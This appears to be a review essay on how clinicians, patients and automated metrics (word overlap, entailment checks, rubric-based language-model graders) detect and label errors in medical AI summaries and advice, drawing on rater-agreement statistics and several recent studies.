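A clinician who has noticed an unsupported statement still has to decide what to call it. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied calls from the first half of 2024 about people with a suspected severe heart attack who needed transfer to a hospital that could reopen the blocked artery. A speech recognition program transcribed 31 of the calls, and GPT-4o summarised the transcripts. For each call, two of seven junior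 doctors listened to the recording and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. One was freedom from hallucination. The researchers defined a hallucination as information that a listener could not verify in the recording.

The average score for this quality was 4.4, which tied with thoroughness for the lowest. But many of the statements raters marked down were reasonable inferences. In one call, a doctor mentioned that the patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the summary gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver disease. In others, the model inferred whether the patient's circulation was stable from the vital signs or from a description of the patient as pale or sweating. The raters called these statements hallucinations because nobody had said them, but did not report them as inaccurate.

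The raters applied the definition correctly, and their strictness has some merit. Confusion in a patient with a heart attack can have other causes, including poor blood flow to the brain, and a doctor who reads "hepatic encephalopathy" may assume that a colleague has already ruled these out. Still, the low score combines such inferences with worse mistakes. Several times, the referring doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary recorded it as given. The receiving doctor, who has not heard the call, may have no way to discover the error. If a summary calls the circulation stable and also lists the blood pressure, the receiving doctor can at least check one against the other. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that future studies score fabrications and valid inferences separately.

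Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, separated deductions from hallucinations in discharge reports from Spanish rehabilitation wards. They compared doctors' reports with reports that GPT-5.2 wrote from the clinical notes under three sets of instructions, and classified every clinical phrase in ten of the reports. A phrase was a deduction if the notes did not state it but a clinician could reasonably infer it. It was a hallucination if the notes neither supported it nor allowed the inference, or if it was clearly wrong.

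| Who or what wrote the reports | Reports | Phrases | Hallucinations | Deductions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 | 297 | 67 (22.6%) | 33 (11.1%) | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2, one prompt for the whole report | 3 | 252 | 16 (6.3%) | 55 (21.8%) | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2, one prompt per section | 3 | 488 | 7 (1.4%) | 123 (25.2%) | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.2, two prompts per section | 2 | 153 | 17 (11.1%) | 23 (15.0%) | 26.1% |
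| All | 10 | 1,190 | 107 (9.0%) | 234 (19.7%) | 28.7% |

If deductions count as hallucinations, the overall rate rises from 9.0% to 28.7%. Both figures include the two reports by doctors, which contained 67 of the 107 hallucinations, so neither measures the model alone. For GPT-5.2 alone, the rate is 4.5% without deductions and 27.0% with them, a sixfold difference that depends entirely on which inferences one considers reasonable.

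Whether deductions count as hallucinations also changes which instructions look best. Using two prompts per section gave the model its highest rate when deductions did not count and its lowest when they did. With only two or three reports per method, neither ranking is reliable. But if a hospital used a table like this one to choose its prompt, the choice would depend mostly on how the table defined a hallucination.

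The doctors' high rate is probably due partly to memory. A doctor who has looked after someone for weeks may remember things that nobody wrote in the notes, and a reader who has only the notes can't tell a memory from an invention. The model has no such memories, so an unsupported phrase in its report is more likely to be invented than the same phrase in a doctor's.

Making deductions a separate class is a clear improvement, but recognising one takes medical knowledge, as in the example of type 1 diabetes and insulin, and a statement labelled as a deduction may still be false. One GPT-4 summary that Shemtob and colleagues tested, written in the winter of 2023–24, reported a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". Worsening control is the usual reason to raise the dose, but this record showed that the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting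 dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. If the record had given no reason, the statement might have passed as a deduction.

That sentence was the only one that any rater in the study called a hallucination. Shemtob and colleagues did not ask for the label, but searched the raters' comments for reports of mistakes. They found 11 in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries. Raters called the other ten AI mistakes inaccurate or incorrect, and called none of the clinicians' mistakes hallucinations. They had guessed correctly about 90% of the time whether a person or a program wrote a summary, so they may have reserved the word for machines, but one case is too few to tell. A count of how often clinicians use the word "hallucination" can therefore be much lower than a count of the errors they see.

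### How much do raters agree?

If two raters seldom find a hallucination, they will agree on most statements even if neither is paying attention, simply because both usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out labels at random, at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

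Suppose two doctors check 100 statements and each marks ten as hallucinations, but only five are the same. They agree on those five and on 85 unmarked statements, so pₒ is 0.90. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), about 0.44. If each instead marks 50 statements and 45 are the same, they again agree on 90 statements, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.80. The same amount of disagreement gives a much lower kappa when hallucinations are rare.

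Researchers often measure agreement on rating scales with a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5.

| Study | What the raters judged | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the model's review of a prescription contained a hallucination | Two senior pharmacists | 0.858 without package inserts, 0.810 with them |
| Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues | Overall quality of a discharge report, from 0 to 3 | Two rehabilitation physicians | 0.354 (weighted) |
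| Wrenn and colleagues | Eight qualities of a call summary, from 1 to 5 | Pairs drawn from seven junior doctors | 0.19 on average (weighted) |

The senior pharmacists counted a statement as a hallucination if it contradicted the drug's package insert or established clinical guidance. They judged two sets of the model's reviews of the same 213 prescriptions, one written from memory and one written with the relevant parts of the inserts. The inserts reduced the number of prescriptions with a hallucination from 42 to 10. If each pharmacist marked about as many as the final count, the kappas imply that they disagreed on roughly ten prescriptions when the model worked from memory and four when it had the inserts. Kappa was slightly lower with the inserts, even though the pharmacists disagreed less often, because there were so few hallucinations to agree about.

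Differences in how narrow the reference is probably explain part of why some raters agreed more than others. Two people who look up the maximum dose in the same insert should get the same answer, whereas two people who judge whether a report is good may be comparing it with different reports. But these studies can't establish this explanation. Only the pharmacists' kappas measure agreement about hallucinations. The 0.354 is for the quality of whole documents, and Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues give no kappa for the labels on individual phrases. The 0.19 averages over all eight qualities, including how useful and how well organised a summary is. The raters, scales and models also differed.

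Other evidence suggests that a narrow reference is not enough to make raters agree. A recording of one phone call is as narrow a reference as a package insert, but in the five call summaries on which raters differed most, freedom from hallucination was one of the three qualities with the largest differences. The annotators of the SHEEP image descriptions had a single picture and detailed written rules, yet they agreed only moderately. Agreement may depend more on whether raters can look up the answer. They can find a dose in an insert, but they have to judge which inferences from a recording or picture are acceptable. Researchers could test this by having the same raters assess the same outputs twice, instructed first to use only the insert and later to use their general clinical knowledge.

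Agreement can also be high when reviewers leave some errors out of the assessment. The pharmacists assessed only the problems that the model explicitly raised, so they did not count false reasons it gave for passing a prescription. Liu and colleagues think their rates are probably too low as a result.

Raters can score carefully and still disagree. One junior doctor rated all five of the most disputed call summaries and gave the lower average score on four of them. This doctor wrote thorough comments, mostly about missing information that could change treatment, mistakes about timing, and inferences that nobody had stated. Perhaps the other raters were right to be more lenient, or perhaps they had listened less carefully. Researchers usually average the scores, which gives a careful rater's score no more weight than the other rater's.

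Most of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed gave no figure for agreement, and the few that did found it low to moderate.

### Normal at 1,800 metres

In the Kenyan study, a hallucination was any fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, and the reviewers found hallucinations in 50 of the 1,469 responses (3.4%). In eight of these, the model had misinterpreted a measurement. For example, it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. Saturation is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, and it is lower at altitude because the air is thinner. A saturation of 95% is expected in Nairobi, which lies at about 1,800 metres.

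At sea level, an oxygen saturation of 95% is near the bottom of the usual range, so a visiting doctor who has worked only on the coast might find the warning sensible and order more tests. A clinical officer in Nairobi sees such readings every day. The warning is therefore a hallucination for the doctor and an ordinary error for the officer, although the doctor may have many more years of training.

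This example also shows that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Two reviewers in London using a textbook range could agree on every flagged reading, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong about patients in Nairobi. A narrow reference makes judgements consistent, but they are correct only if the reference suits the patients. Agweyu and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting doctors who had trained and were registered in Kenya.

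In the largest identifiable group of hallucinations, 14 of the 50, the model misread drug names or abbreviations. For example, it expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". In eight more responses, the model contradicted the notes, for instance by stating there were no signs of dehydration when the clinician had recorded nothing about it. For another 20, the reviewers did not explain clearly enough why they used the label, so nobody can now check whether another doctor would agree with them.

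### Agreeing on the error but not on the harm

Harmful advice and hallucinations overlapped only partly in Kenya. Reviewers found 115 harmful responses and 50 with hallucinations, so at least 65 of the harmful ones contained nothing that they called a hallucination. The most common problems were an unsuitable drug (54 cases) and failure to mention an important alternative diagnosis (37 cases), and a response can make the second mistake without saying anything false.

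The reviewers also judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses must have been among them. A long response can follow the guidelines in most respects and still recommend one wrong antibiotic. Checking only whether each response as a whole followed the guidelines would therefore have missed most of the responses that the same doctors considered harmful.

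Judgements of harm depended more on the reviewer than is desirable. The reviewers rated 37 of the harmful responses as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. One of the 30 doctors recruited for the panel gave 10 of the 37 major ratings. This doctor may have seen worse cases or had a lower threshold. When the researchers re-examined the major ratings, they found that many were judgement calls rather than clear errors.

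All the reviewers had attended a half-day workshop and scored 30 practice records, which four of the study's authors had also scored. The four usually settled on one correct answer for each question. Occasionally they split two against two, and both answers were accepted. This is an honest way to handle a question that experts can't settle, and better than having a fifth person break the tie. Since even the experts split, some disagreement will remain among reviewers however well they are trained.

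Liu and colleagues didn't grade severity, so their high kappas show only that the pharmacists agreed on which statements were wrong. The pharmacists might have agreed less if they had also had to grade errors as major or minor, as in Asgari and colleagues' study. A pharmacist can check a package insert to see whether a dose is too high, but the insert doesn't show whether a particular patient would have come to harm before somebody noticed.

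### Would a specialist notice more?

Granstedt and colleagues expect plausibility to depend on what the observer knows, which suggests that specialists should catch more errors in their own field than generalists do. The evidence from these studies is indirect because none of them showed the same errors to both groups.

The prescription study suggests that experience helps. When the junior pharmacists worked without the model, they found just over half of the problems the senior panel had settled on, and their kappas against the panel's verdicts were 0.554 and 0.520. But the study defined a correct answer as the panel's verdict, so its design could not show that the juniors were better than the panel, although they were better on the three prescriptions that the panel later reclassified.

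Specialists can also disagree with one another. The two raters with a kappa of 0.354 were both certified in rehabilitation medicine and judged reports from their own field.

More training can also make doctors less willing to take advice. Agweyu and colleagues describe a simulated-patient test of G-AMIE, a Google system based on the now-outdated Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Nurse practitioners and physician associates who used the system appeared to do better than primary care physicians, who had more training. The physicians were more confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, but these were no better and sometimes worse.

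A doctor that confident might reject more of a program's errors than a less experienced colleague would, simply by rejecting more of everything it suggests. In a test that contained only wrong advice, this doctor would look like an excellent judge of errors. To find out whether specialists can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to show them both.

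## Which errors do patients accept, and which do they catch?

Patients often accept wrong advice about medicine in general, but they can catch errors about themselves that a doctor new to the case has no reason to doubt. Most of the evidence on wrong advice comes from experiments in which volunteers judge answers to someone else's question, while the evidence on personal errors comes from surveys of people who have read their own medical records.

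### Convincing answers from an old model

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions from the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. The experiment is dated, since GPT-3 is from 2020. *NEJM AI* published the paper in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

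Four doctors judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these ratings to put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. They took 30 answers from each group and added 30 written by HealthTap doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers drawn at random from these 90, without knowing who or what had written them, and imagined that they had asked each question themselves.

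| Participants' judgement | HealthTap doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' answers in the first three rows. The low-accuracy AI answers scored about as well as the doctors' in every row, and willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three groups. Another 98 people tried to guess whether a doctor or a program had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

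Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been acceptable, so the 87% is not necessarily an acceptance rate for errors. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The doctors also seem to have known that a program had written the answers. When three of them later rated the HealthTap answers, they scored the AI answers as less accurate than those, but six other doctors who did not know the source found no significant difference.

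The comparison with doctors also favors the AI. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that the doctors on the forum are volunteers and may not be giving their best answers. Some of the answers contain typos and half-finished sentences, and participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's.

Still, participants judged 87% of the doubtful AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the good ones, so they barely told the two apart. Shekar and colleagues expected the same to hold for newer models. They acknowledged that the participants had not asked the questions themselves and lacked a patient's existing knowledge of the condition.

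### Wrong advice about five symptoms

In *But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026), participants were better at spotting wrong advice. In August 2025, 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judged 15 short chatbot answers about five health problems. At the researchers' request, an AI service called Genspark wrote two correct answers and one wrong answer for each problem. The researchers decided which answers were wrong, and no clinician checked their decisions.

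| Wrong advice about | Tone | Disclaimer | Called inaccurate | Neutral | Called accurate | Would follow (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Tentative | No | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% | 3.75 |
| Rash | Confident | No | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% | 2.87 |
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | No | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% | 3.71 |
| Heartburn | Confident | Yes | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 2.44 |
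| Child's high fever | Confident | No | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% | 2.54 |

Overall, participants called 23% of the wrong answers accurate, compared with 75% of the correct ones. The gap is much wider than in the GPT-3 experiment, but the two studies differ too much to show that the public has become more careful. In this one, Genspark made the errors on purpose, participants knew that the answers came from a chatbot, and they could choose "neutral", whereas the earlier participants had to say yes or no.

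Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people detect false reassurance more easily for symptoms whose danger is well known, such as chest pain or a child's fever, than for a rash or heartburn. Their figures support this for fever but not for chest pain, since far fewer people rejected the wrong advice about chest pain than about heartburn.

An answer's wording may do more than its topic to explain whether patients catch an error. The heartburn answer was to ignore the symptom because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and many people distrust the word "never". The headache answer gave eye strain or dehydration as the cause and rest and water as the remedy. That would be reasonable advice for many headaches, so to see the mistake, a patient would have to know that disturbed vision can be a sign of something worse.

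Practice may also have affected the results, because all participants saw the answers in the same order. If the scenario numbers follow that order, the wrong answers about heartburn and fever, which participants rejected most often, came last. By then, participants would have seen three wrong answers and may have been looking for more.

### Tone, disclaimers and expectations

Participants hardly noticed the difference between a confident and a tentative tone. They rated how confident each answer sounded from 1 to 7. Averaging the published scores gives 5.4 for correct answers in a confident tone and 5.3 for correct answers in a tentative one. For wrong answers, the averages are 4.0 and 4.1. Correct answers therefore scored more than a point higher than wrong ones in either tone. People may hear confidence in advice they already believe, or the two tones may have been too similar. Denecke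 and Gabarron did not check whether the tones were different enough.

The two wrong answers that the fewest people rejected were both tentative. Hedging may make a false statement easier to accept because it claims less, although two answers on different topics can't establish this. Hedged answers also raise a problem for Kim and colleagues' definition, which excludes answers that express uncertainty. More than a third of participants accepted the headache answer, but it might not count as a hallucination because it contains "probably".

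Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether participants would have sought a second opinion. About 89% would have sought one after the wrong advice on heartburn, which carried a disclaimer, and about 88% after the wrong advice on chest pain or rashes, which did not. Only 50% would have sought one after correct advice about a rash, which also carried a disclaimer.

This is weak evidence that disclaimers fail, because the survey did not present the same answer with and without one, and the disclaimers varied. The heartburn answer was also a poor test because most people rejected it, and someone who already distrusts advice does not need a disclaimer to look elsewhere. A better experiment would count how many people who believe a wrong answer decide to check it, with and without a disclaimer.

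People also judge advice by whether it fits what they expect. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from July 2025 in which 1,502 American adults read advice that they believed came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of the advice was intuitive, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Some was accurate but counterintuitive, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when other details made a heart attack unlikely.

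Participants rated the credibility of intuitive advice at 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, and of counterintuitive advice at 3.12. The gap was 0.48 for chest discomfort and 0.20 for a question about diet and cholesterol. Advice attributed to a human nurse scored 3.53, compared with 3.13 for an AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT, so counterintuitive content lowered credibility about as much as an AI label did.

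All the medical advice on diet and chest discomfort was correct, so the experiment shows people doubting true statements but doesn't test whether they accept false ones. Readers who judge advice by their expectations will probably accept errors that match them. They would likely reject advice to ignore chest pain, but may well believe a false warning that sends them to hospital unnecessarily.

### What patients know about themselves

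In all these experiments, participants judged advice about a case that was not their own, so unlike patients reading their own records, they had no memories to check it against. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three American health systems. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one of their visit notes in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, not counting typing errors. Of those who had, 42.3% considered the worst one serious. The survey predates AI-written notes, so it shows what patients can catch but not how often AI makes such errors.

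One patient had had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread, but a note called it "disseminated cancer", meaning cancer that has spread. Another physician believed the note and offered condolences, while the patient recognized the error. A pianist who saw a doctor about pain in one hand later read in the note that there was no such pain. A third patient complained that a cardiologist's notes said the patient "denied" symptoms the cardiologist had never asked about.

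Patients can catch errors like these without medical training because they were at the visit and know what they felt and said. Other patients caught errors by comparing documents. One found that the summary of a pathology report listed two lymph nodes with cancer while the full report listed three. Any careful reader could have noticed the difference, but the patient had the strongest reason to look. The physician had read only the summary, and the third node changed the treatment.

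Bell and colleagues did not verify the reported mistakes, and some may have been disagreements. A few respondents first learned from their notes that they had had a heart attack or an irregular heartbeat. A patient who trusted memory over the record in such a case would reject something true.

The 21.1% is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the notes contained. People who had read four or more notes were more likely to report a mistake than people who had read only one (27.0% against 9.9%), partly because they had more chances to find one. Patients reported fewer mistakes in other surveys. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (2021), 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) identified errors in their records, and respondents to *Patients' Experiences of Web-Based Access to Electronic Health Records in Finland* rarely mentioned serious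 errors.

Patients are probably best at catching errors in text about their own conditions and medicines. In *Patients' perceptions of their doctors' notes and after‐visit summaries*, patients at clinics for people with low incomes or no insurance found inaccuracies mainly in the problem list and the medication section. Software typically fills in both from other parts of the record, so an old drug can reappear without anyone typing it.

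The same should apply to notes drafted by AI scribes, which are programs that listen to consultations. But two evaluations of scribes relied on clinicians to find the errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of 7,545 notes from July and August 2024. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited their own notes, while patients answered questions about their satisfaction.

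A clinician who was at the visit can catch many errors, but not all that a patient could. Suppose a patient mentions her sister's hysterectomy and the program records it as her own. The doctor may not remember whose operation it was, but the patient will know. MDLinx's *Please, please proofread your AI notes* describes a physician assistant who, while seriously ill, found several inaccuracies in AI-written notes of their own appointments. This is one anonymous account from Reddit, and its writer had medical training as well as firsthand knowledge of the case.

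### Expertise is not a single scale

Patients and doctors can't be ranked on a single scale of expertise, because each can catch errors that the other misses. The physician who sent condolences missed an error that the patient caught, and a doctor would presumably catch the headache advice that more than a third of lay participants accepted.

An average across topics can't show whether a patient or a doctor is the better judge, because each may be better on different topics. In an invented example, a patient accepts 2% of false statements about her own history and 80% of false statements about how drugs interact. A doctor who has never met her accepts 70% of the false statements about her history and 5% of those about drug interactions.

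| Share of errors that concern her history | Accepted by the patient | Accepted by the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 64% |
| 52% | 39% | 39% |
| 10% | 72% | 12% |

The patient and the doctor are the same people in the first row and the last, but the patient is the better judge of a summary of her past and the doctor of a treatment plan.

The survey of visit notes seems to support a single scale, because people with more education reported more mistakes even in their own notes. Mistakes were reported by 25.6% of those with a master's degree or doctorate and 12.0% of those who had not gone beyond high school, and by 30.9% of people who worked in health care and 19.4% of others. General knowledge evidently helps, though some of the difference may come from greater confidence in calling a doctor's statement a mistake.

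Patients in fair or poor health reported mistakes more often than healthier patients (27.7% against 19.9%), even though being ill does not give them medical training. After adjustment for age, education, the number of notes read and other factors, the sicker patients were 1.89 times as likely to report a serious mistake. They may know their conditions better, or their notes may contain more errors.

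The simplest reading is that knowledge of medicine and knowledge of the case both help people catch errors, and that a person can have either without the other. The clinical officers in Nairobi also had the advantage of knowing which oxygen readings are normal at their altitude. Calling an observer "expert" or "lay" leaves out these differences in knowledge.

Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between how well people thought they understood health information and how much they trusted the chatbot. Their model tested trust in all the answers together, so the result doesn't rule out that such knowledge helps people judge the advice. Someone who trusts correct advice more and wrong advice less can have the same average trust as someone who can't tell them apart.

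### What a patient can do about an error

A patient who catches an error still has to persuade somebody to correct it. Some patients in Bell and colleagues' survey got a correction immediately, including one whose note wrongly said she did not carry a BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer. Others spent months trying, or never heard back. One patient had been sober for six years, but the record still listed social drinking. The patient knew this was wrong, but each new doctor believed it.

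Accepting an error does not always lead to harm either. Only 42% of Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected the wrong advice about chest pain, but 88% said they would seek a second opinion. So at least 46% of all participants, or about four-fifths of those who had not rejected the advice, wanted a second opinion anyway. These are stated intentions, and even a short delay matters with a heart attack, but a second opinion gives someone else a chance to catch the error.

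The expected loss in the blood thinner example rested on the assumption that everyone who accepts an error acts on it. For patients, it makes sense to add the probability of acting without asking anyone:

expected loss = acceptance rate × probability of acting unaided × loss

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells people to stop taking a heart drug, 60% believe it, and stopping causes a loss of 10 units. If one believer in five stops without asking a clinician, and clinicians always catch the error, the expected loss per person is 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. If people have no clinician to ask and every believer stops, it is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The expected loss is five times as high for the second group, even though both groups find the advice equally plausible.

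Shekar and colleagues worry, in discussing the GPT-3 experiment, that low-accuracy answers lead people to seek unnecessary medical attention. Some visits would be unnecessary, but a visit may be the best chance for someone who has believed a wrong answer to find out that it was wrong.

Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults between August 2025 and January 2026 for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. The interviewees commonly used AI before seeing a doctor to decide how serious their symptoms were and whether to seek care, and to look after themselves in the meantime. In a follow-up survey of 546 people, those who rated the AI's explanations more highly also felt better able to judge their symptoms. But a convincing wrong answer could also make people feel better able to judge, so this finding doesn't show that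 they judged correctly.

The survey included only people who had seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months. It therefore left out people who asked an AI and then didn't see a professional, and they are the least likely to find out if the answer was wrong.

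## What does an automated metric count as an error?

An automated metric is a program that scores outputs without a human judge. It counts as an error any difference that its method of comparison detects. Some metrics compare the output's words with a reference, some compare meanings, and some use a language model to judge the output. Each misses some errors, though not necessarily the ones a human reader would miss.

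### Shared words

The simplest text metrics count the words that two texts have in common. Suppose a radiologist reports "no evidence of pneumothorax", meaning that the scan shows no air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. One program writes "evidence of pneumothorax", which is the opposite, and another writes "pneumothorax is absent", which is correct. Precision is the share of a program's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the program's text, and F1 combines the two:

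F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Text | Correct? | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "evidence of pneumothorax" | No | 3 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| "pneumothorax is absent" | Yes | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.29 |

The false sentence scores three times as high as the correct one. Counting pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words widens the gap, with 0.80 for the false sentence and zero for the correct one. In a longer text, a single wrong or missing word barely lowers the score. If a program copies a 100-word report but leaves out one "no", the copy's F1 is 0.995, the same as if it had left out "the".

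Word overlap is a poor measure of clinical text because one word often determines whether a finding is reported as present. It would easily miss negations like those Asgari and colleagues found in consultation notes, since an instruction to stop a drug may differ by only a word or two from one to keep taking it.

### Meanings and findings

An entailment check uses a language model to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If the radiologist's report says "no evidence of pneumothorax", the check should recognise that "evidence of pneumothorax" contradicts it. "Pneumothorax is absent" is harder to classify. It doesn't strictly follow from the report, because a small pneumothorax may not show on an X-ray, but doctors often use the two phrases interchangeably. A checker that applies strict logic would therefore mark a harmless paraphrase as unsupported.

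An entailment check also depends on the text it treats as the source. If a discharge summary presents an outdated walking score as current, as in the Kyoto example, a check of the score alone would pass it because the hospital record contains that score. The check can also miss omissions, because the record may support every statement in a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. Reversing the check, to see whether the summary covers every statement in the record, would find the missing allergy, but it would also flag every detail that the writer was right to leave out.

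Metrics for radiology reports can avoid part of this problem by turning each report into a list of findings, each marked as present, absent or uncertain, and comparing the lists. "No evidence of pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax is absent" then become the same entry. But such a metric misses anything the list doesn't record. If the list contains only the name and status of each finding, a tumour in the left lung matches a tumour in the right.

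A metric can also weight findings by clinical significance. For example, a hypothetical metric deducts 10 points for a missed pneumothorax and 1 for a missed old rib fracture, while a simple count would treat them as equal. The weights are an improvement for most patients. But whoever sets them doesn't yet know what the report is for, and an old rib fracture may be the most important finding in the scan of a child who might have been abused. Comparing the scores with radiologists' ratings is a sensible way to test the weights, but the average correlation could be good even if the weights fail on rare cases like this one.

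### A language model as the judge

Researchers increasingly give a language model the question and the answer and have it produce a score. The model can handle paraphrases and negations, but it may accept a false statement if it lacks the relevant knowledge. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, University of Oxford, September 2026) measured how much this matters.

The study used 490 medical questions from the MedHallu test set, which supplies a correct answer and a false one to each. A language model wrote the false answers, and the set labels them easy, medium or hard according to how many of three other models failed to detect them. "Hard" therefore means plausible to language models, and doctors might rank the same answers differently.

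A grader model scored both answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that someone has written in advance. Farrow and colleagues summarised the scores with a measure called paired AUROC. Each pair counts as 1 if the correct answer scores higher, 0 if the false one does, and one half if they tie, and the measure is the average over all pairs:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × share of ties

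A value of 1 means that the correct answer always scores higher. A coin toss would achieve 0.5, and so would a metric that gave every pair a tie.

One rubric used the same general criteria for every question, such as that the answer must be medically accurate. The grader had to decide what was accurate, so using this rubric was much like asking a model for its opinion. Another rubric contained specific facts for each question.

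| Grader | General rubric | Specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | 0.583 | 0.785 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.794 | 0.826 |

With the general rubric, the result depended heavily on the grader. On the hard questions, Qwen3-14B scored the false answer higher in 46.7% of pairs and the correct answer higher in 26.2%. With the specific rubric, the small model did almost as well as the large one, because it no longer had to know the facts. Removing the criteria that checked facts lowered GPT-4.1's paired AUROC on hard questions from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

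The program that wrote the specific rubrics had access to the research abstracts the questions were based on, which is close to having the answers. Even under these unusually favourable conditions, GPT-4.1 preferred the false answer in 19% of the hard pairs.

### Planted errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues tested rubrics that researchers already use by planting errors in answers to questions from three medical benchmarks. One of them, HealthBench, contains 5,000 conversations about health, of which the study used 500. Each conversation has a rubric that doctors helped write. Each criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points, and the score is the total divided by the positive points available.

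OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, wrote the original answers. Two other models selected which of 13 types of error could apply to each answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then introduced one error at a time without changing the rest of the answer. A program limited the size of each edit. A language model checked that the error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or management, and that the answer still read fluently. Each benchmark's usual grader then scored the original and edited answers against that benchmark's rubric.

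Farrow and colleagues call the planted errors hallucinations, which they define as convincing but incorrect responses. But they tested only whether the altered answers were fluent, not how many patients or clinicians would believe them. The results are therefore about errors, some of which a given reader might not find convincing.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
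|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

A tie was the most common result on every benchmark. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for advising a feverish patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts, 3 for recommending fluids, and 2 for using plain language. Two answers that meet all three criteria would tie at 10 out of 10, even if one recommends the right dose of paracetamol and the other recommends ten times as much.

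A paired AUROC of about 0.6 can describe two different kinds of metric. One scores the better answer higher in 60% of pairs and lower in the other 40%. The other gives tied scores in 80% of pairs and scores the better answer higher in the remaining 20%. HealthBench lies between them. When its scores for the two answers differed, the original answer scored higher about 74% of the time, so its main weakness is that most errors don't affect the score.

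Some of the altered answers probably scored higher by chance. When Farrow and colleagues regraded the same HealthBench pairs on another day with the same grader and settings, the result changed for about 13% of them. Some of the original answers presumably also scored higher by chance, so the 31.1% may include pairs in which the rubric did not detect the error.

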